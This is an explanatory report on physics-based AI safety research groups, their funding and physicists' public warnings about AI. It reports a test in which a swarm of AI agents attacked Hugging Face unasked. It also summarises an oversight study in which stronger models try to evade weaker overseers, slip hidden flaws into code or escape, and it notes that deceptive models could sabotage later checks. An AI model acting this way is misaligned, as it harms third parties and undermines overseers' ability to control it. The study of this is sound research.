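NTT Research, the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, has its own group. It began as a team in an optical computing laboratory, which wanted to understand neural networks to build machines that use less energy. In April 2025 the company made the group independent under Hidenori Tanaka, whose experiments with image generators were described earlier with the toy models. NTT Research (2025) named a core team of three and planned further work with Ganguli. The company now calls the group a laboratory.

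Unlike most of the university programs, NTT lists safety and trust among its group's goals. It wants to build ethics into a model from within instead of adding it by fine-tuning after training. This is still only a hope, but the group has a more specific plan for pursuing it. Researchers plan to create artificial settings that they fully control and observe step by step what a network learns in them.

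A year earlier the company's foundation had funded a fellowship program in the "physics of intelligence" at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. According to NTT Research (2024), the gift would total over $1.7 million if renewed for the full five years, enough to support two postdocs, equipment and travel. Harvard decides how to spend the money.

### Safety organizations

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, mainly introduces scientists from other fields to AI safety. About 20 fellows a year spend three months on a project with a safety researcher. The 2026 fellowship took place in London and paid $4,000 a month plus help with housing. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows were more senior than earlier ones and produced more complete research.

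Principles of Intelligence has also moved closer to universities. It and the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto, advertised two-year postdoctoral positions on the mathematics of interpretability. The topics include mean-field theory, renormalization and the geometry of the loss, all familiar from the physics of learning.

Timaeus develops singular learning theory for alignment. Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel introduced the organization in *Announcing Timaeus* (2023). By spring 2026, Timaeus had about 20 people in Berkeley, Melbourne, London and elsewhere, and was preparing a program for tenured professors who wanted to contribute without giving up their posts.

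In June 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, to found a nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they did so because "alignment is not on track". They called it Sequent, then renamed it Resolution two weeks later after learning that another startup had the same name. Resolution's listed founders include Hoogland, UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had left a tenured university job to work on singular learning theory. Physics-style theory is only one part of its research.

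Simplex, which Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded in 2024, studies the belief states inside transformers. In August 2025, *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) described Simplex as a grantee of the Astera Institute, a private research organization in California. Simplex now leads Astera's safety work. Astera's job advertisement *Research Scientist* puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion, so Simplex may have steadier support than a group that must apply for each grant.

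Astera's *Senior Research Scientist* sums up the team's outlook as "understanding is safety." This is too strong, because developers can also use understanding to make a system more capable, and Astera itself has a separate effort to build general intelligence using ideas from neuroscience. The institute says it considers possible harms before releasing code or results.

### The 2025 Grand Challenge

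Apart Research, which runs short AI safety competitions, organized the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge with PIBBSS and Timaeus from 25 to 27 July 2025. Participants competed online or at local hubs for $2,000 in prizes. They could submit experiments and calculations, or a written proposal connecting an idea from physics to a safety problem. The proposal option was meant to let physicists without experience training neural networks take part.

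The organizers suggested five areas:

- better theoretical foundations for interpretability
- how networks generalize from their training data
- mathematical models of the structure in data
- limits on how badly a model can behave
- scaling laws and sudden changes in ability.

They also warned entrants that terms such as "universality" may not carry over from physics, and asked them to consider when a simplified model stops being valid. Mentors included Hoogland, Riechers, Eric Michaud and Daniel Kunin, so the event brought together safety researchers and people working on deep learning theory more generally. Each team received $400 of computing credit, according to the announcement *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* (2025). At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would rent one processor for 160 hours, plenty for a toy model but far too little to train a large one.

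The organizers expected most experimental entries to make only small advances. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint* records five people at the Cape Town hub, which is weak evidence about attendance elsewhere. Without a count of entries or a later survey of participants, it is hard to tell whether the weekend brought any physicists into safety research permanently.

### How much academic programs work on safety

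The university programs seldom mention safety. Neither the Simons Foundation's launch announcement nor any of the eight abstracts in its *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*, held in September 2026, refers to safety or alignment, though the meeting's stated goals include "more robust AI". IAIFI speaks of reliable and interpretable systems, and according to the grant description in the National Science Foundation's *NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI)*, society needs trustworthy AI as much as physics does. But physicists usually trust a network if its answers are accurate and its errors are well understood. A network that meets this standard when sorting particle collisions provides no evidence about whether a chatbot will follow its developers' intentions.

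But counting words underestimates the overlap. At the Simons meeting, Saxe asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. In a controlled artificial task, he found that transformers first strengthened simple steps and then combined them into new procedures, solving problems that had been nearly impossible for them. If language models do the same, developers who test for dangerous abilities only before reinforcement learning could miss some. Another speaker, Michael Douglas, described solvable models of step-by-step reasoning that predict when longer reasoning helps and when it makes answers worse.

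Joint work also connects the two sides. Max Tegmark, Michaud and Ziming Liu were affiliated with IAIFI when they wrote several of the interpretability papers discussed earlier, and Bahri worked with Kaplan on scaling laws. Krzakala has studied how classifiers can resist deliberate attacks. But these researchers chose their projects individually, and none of the projects required the institutes to adopt safety as a goal.

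The clearest case of academic physicists receiving alignment funding comes from outside both university programs. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three projects in detail, including one by Ganguli and the Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein, both members of the Simons collaboration. They want to make the outcome of training more predictable.

In ordinary training, the parameters move as if against friction, losing energy until they stop in some valley of the loss landscape, and nobody can predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method in which the parameters move without friction and never stop. The parameters slow down where the loss is low, so they spend most of their time there. If the motion explores the landscape thoroughly, a known formula gives the probability of finding the parameters in each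 region.

This would help with a weakness of singular learning theory, whose theorems assume a known probability distribution that ordinary gradient descent may not follow. Ganguli and Silverstein plan to test the method on larger networks and see whether it can steer training toward an aligned solution even when a misaligned one is simpler. They would still need a way to recognize which solutions are aligned.

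### Money and staff

Until 2026 the university programs were better funded than the safety groups that used similar methods. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, supported two of those groups, PIBBSS and Timaeus. It recommended $239,000 for PIBBSS in 2023 and far more in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) lists the amount for Timaeus.

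| Program | Funding | People |
|---|---|---|
| IAIFI | $4.98 million a year from 2026 | Researchers at five universities |
| Simons collaboration | Up to $2 million a year | 17 listed members |
| PIBBSS | $1.69 million in grants, April 2025 | About 20 summer fellows |
| Timaeus | $1.56 million in grants, January 2025 | About 20 staff in 2026 |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million in total | 60 projects in the first round |

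The comparison is rough. Universities pay professors' salaries separately, IAIFI spends much of its budget on particle physics and astronomy, and PIBBSS and Timaeus also had other funders. The Alignment Project covers economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics and learning theory.

The balance of funding then changed abruptly. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, which appears to be Resolution's announcement, describes a grant about 100 times as large as the one Timaeus received in January 2025. The grant is almost five times the roughly $33 million that IAIFI and the Simons collaboration can together expect over their current terms. It is unclear how much of it will fund work on singular learning theory or other ideas from physics.

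Coefficient Giving will be the only funder at first. If its priorities change, a large part of this research could lose support at once. The Alignment Project has more backers, but some of them are AI companies, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

### What keeps the two sides apart, and what has changed

Funders' aims probably explain much of the distance between these programs and safety research. NSF pays IAIFI to advance physics and AI together, and the Simons Foundation pays for basic science. Neither forbids research on safety, but a professor who has promised new results on learning dynamics has little reason to spend the grant on studying deception in language models. Safety funders want research that could affect future AI systems within a few years, while a theory may take a decade to become useful.

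Academic careers add to the problem because postdocs need publications that a physics or computer science department will value. Simon and colleagues complained that conference reviewers undervalue simple results, and those reviewers may also undervalue a careful but unsuccessful search for a safety guarantee. Programs that let scientists keep their academic posts, as Timaeus planned, reduce the risk for professors but do less for people who don't yet have a permanent job.

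Limited access to large models is another obstacle. Testing a theory of training requires the training data and many saved versions of the network, which companies rarely release for their best models. Douglas's group studies reasoning in fully open mathematical models for this reason. UK AISI says its funding is meant to supply the people, time and computing power that alignment research has lacked, but computing power doesn't give outside physicists access to a company's data.

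Since 2025, grants and joint positions have started to lower these barriers, and AI assistants may lower them further. Timaeus reported in 2026 that its AI systems did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code, and that checking their work had become the main bottleneck. It compared this job to supervising graduate students, so professors who know little about engineering large models may already have one of the skills these groups need most.

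## Physicists as founders and public voices of concern about AI

Several physicists have founded organizations that campaign for limits on AI, while Dario Amodei, who started out in physics, runs a company that builds it. Campaigners often compare themselves to the physicists who developed the atomic bomb and then tried to control it.

### The nuclear precedent

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their uranium results secret from Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. That summer Szilard helped write a letter that Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition did not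 reach Truman in time.

In 1955 Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others, mostly physicists, issued a manifesto urging governments to renounce war because hydrogen bombs might end the human race. One signatory, Joseph Rotblat, had left the Manhattan Project in 1944. He helped organize a meeting of 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. At later Pugwash conferences, Soviet and American scientists discussed how to detect secret nuclear tests, and these discussions helped prepare the partial test ban of 1963.

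The comparison fits the people involved. In both cases, some of the builders were among the first to warn of the dangers, and they had started building partly because they feared someone worse would build it first. In 2023, the leaders of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The comparison works less well for the technology. By 1955 atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and physicists could calculate the damage a larger one would do. Nobody can calculate when an AI system would escape human control. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. The data centers that train the largest models are also hard to hide, but anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy them. A ban on AI would also affect the hundreds of millions of people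 to whom companies sell it, whereas the bombs belonged to governments.

### From research to prohibition

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilization about an even chance of surviving the century in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. In 2012 he founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer with a physics degree. The centre studies AI, engineered diseases and other global dangers.

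Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the subject to a wider public in 2014 with *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design. They asked only for more research, and complained that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes was doing it. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell advised one of those institutes, the Cambridge center, as Moss (2014) noted, and Tegmark had just helped found another, the Future of Life Institute.

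The institute's other founders included Tallinn and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but made no demands of companies. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, and by July it had awarded grants to 37 research teams.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, Russell and John Hopfield. No laboratory paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company about two weeks before the letter appeared. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected companies to stop. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but "no company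 can pause alone." Szilard had faced the same problem when he tried to keep the uranium results unpublished.

The institute's next major statement, on 22 October 2025, called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Wilczek, the astrophysicist John Mather, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement's own site, *Statement on Superintelligence*, later showed more than 71,000, and a 2026 listing by the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015.

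In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Tegmark summarized this as 95 percent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. His summary goes further than the poll, since people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing the race.

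The prohibition has not become law in the United States, although *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for one in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the same month that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. Their proposal is much weaker than a prohibition because the companies would set the limits and could raise them.

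### The Compton constant

Before the first atomic test, physicists checked whether the explosion could start nuclear reactions in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the heated air would radiate energy faster than the reactions could supply it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped at a risk of about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Retellings give other figures. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives three in 100,000, about 90 times the Guardian's figure, and calls the story apocryphal. The physicists' own report compares the gain and loss of energy and contains no probability.

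Tegmark, a coauthor of the 2025 paper, wants AI companies to calculate a similar number, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. He and his colleagues call it the Compton constant. Their model treats oversight as a game between a weaker, trusted system and a stronger one that tries to get past it. Each has a rating like those of chess players, and the overseer wins with probability

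p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating at that game and H is its opponent's. An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues then modeled how skill at each game depends on general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. Language models roughly followed this curve in a simple counting game. The researchers fitted lines for four games meant to resemble oversight and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

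| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing story | Overseer | 9.4% |

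The estimates allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next, so every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Neither side has a built-in advantage | Overseer has a 600-point advantage |
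|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 68% |

Extra steps help only if the game already favors the overseer. The answer therefore depends mostly on the fitted lines, which must be extrapolated to systems that nobody has built. The researchers also assume that the steps are independent, but a deceptive model that passed one check could sabotage the next.

The games are far from real oversight. A judge who guesses gets half of the debates right, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. In Wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped. More capable opponents did better at Backdoor Code because more of their programs worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot. The researchers had told all the opponents to misbehave. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say realistic tests would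 give a better estimate of the constant.

Tegmark nevertheless told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to 90 percent, but no such claim about superintelligence appears in the paper's main text. The wartime physicists could calculate both sides of their comparison from measured reactions and known laws. Comparable inputs do not yet exist for the Compton constant, but it is still reasonable to ask companies to publish an estimate and its assumptions.

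Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing the passenger's family. The passenger can refuse, but most people who would bear the risk from superintelligence have no such choice. Repeated risks also accumulate. If every new generation of AI carried a 10 percent risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

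### Warning from inside a company

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that 2023 models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for technical research, but it is weaker against the letter's other aim of giving governments time to write rules.

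Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI was now helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to accept at once
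- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compared the dispute to Oppenheimer's with Truman, though Amodei, unlike Oppenheimer, runs the company that makes the technology.

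Karpf (2026) made that his main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubting that an industry could restrain itself when Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that bank supervisors, on whom Amodei modeled the evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic's share sale went ahead on 19 November, the same day as a protest at the company.

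The Future of Life Institute wanted legally binding rules from the start. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), now the institute's president, welcomed calls for pacing but demanded licenses before development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026) moved some way toward this position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

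Both men now want laws, so their main disagreement is about whether a careful company should keep building. Amodei says a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, and that the gain in safety isn't worth it if the best safety practices are still inadequate.

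### Skeptics trained in physics

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, rejects the premise of these warnings. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he argues that people who predict runaway superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing, and assume that exponential trends will continue when limited resources will eventually stop them. He also thinks that stories about all-powerful future machines flatter the industry and distract from the harm it already does.

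Exponential growth does end, but it may reach a dangerous level first. The attack on Hugging Face did not require superintelligence, so the choice between present harms and loss of control is less clear than it once was. Becker's point about flattery is a good reason to distrust companies' forecasts, but campaigners who want to stop those companies make similar forecasts.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, starts from nearly the same premise as Tegmark, that physics allows a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including a brain, so a machine that thinks like a person must be possible. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can already understand anything that can be explained. In his view, a machine could be faster and have more memory, but no mind could be superior to ours in kind. He also argues that creating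 a machine that thinks like a person requires a new theory of how minds invent explanations, and that the machine would be a person, whom we should persuade and educate rather than control.

Even if Deutsch is right about understanding, speed alone could be dangerous. A mind that worked 1,000 times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A system can also do great damage without being a person or inventing explanations. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea of a superior mind we couldn't understand than against the risk of losing control of AI.

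### Is authority in physics evidence about AI?

Physicists' warnings arguably deserve some weight. Statistical physics has contributed to the theory of neural networks since the 1980s, and some of those who issue warnings have studied networks themselves. Tegmark, for example, has worked on grokking and on how language models add numbers. Physicists also have practice estimating quantities they cannot measure directly and asking which assumption matters most.

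The case against giving physicists' warnings about AI extra weight is that people listen to famous physicists even on subjects outside their expertise. Szilard and Rotblat knew in detail the physics of the weapon they warned about, but Hawking's work on black holes gave him no comparable knowledge of neural networks. People collecting famous signatures for a campaign also have no reason to seek out physicists who disagree. And physicists can accept the same physical laws yet reach opposite conclusions about AI, as Tegmark and Deutsch do.

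Tegmark told The Guardian, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that "as a physicist" he sees no law of physics that prevents machines from being more intelligent than people. He is right, but physics also permits spacecraft that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and few people expect one soon. When superintelligence might arrive, what it would try to do and whether people could stop it are questions about engineering, training and institutions. A physicist's record of work on AI is better evidence of expertise on these questions than a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force.
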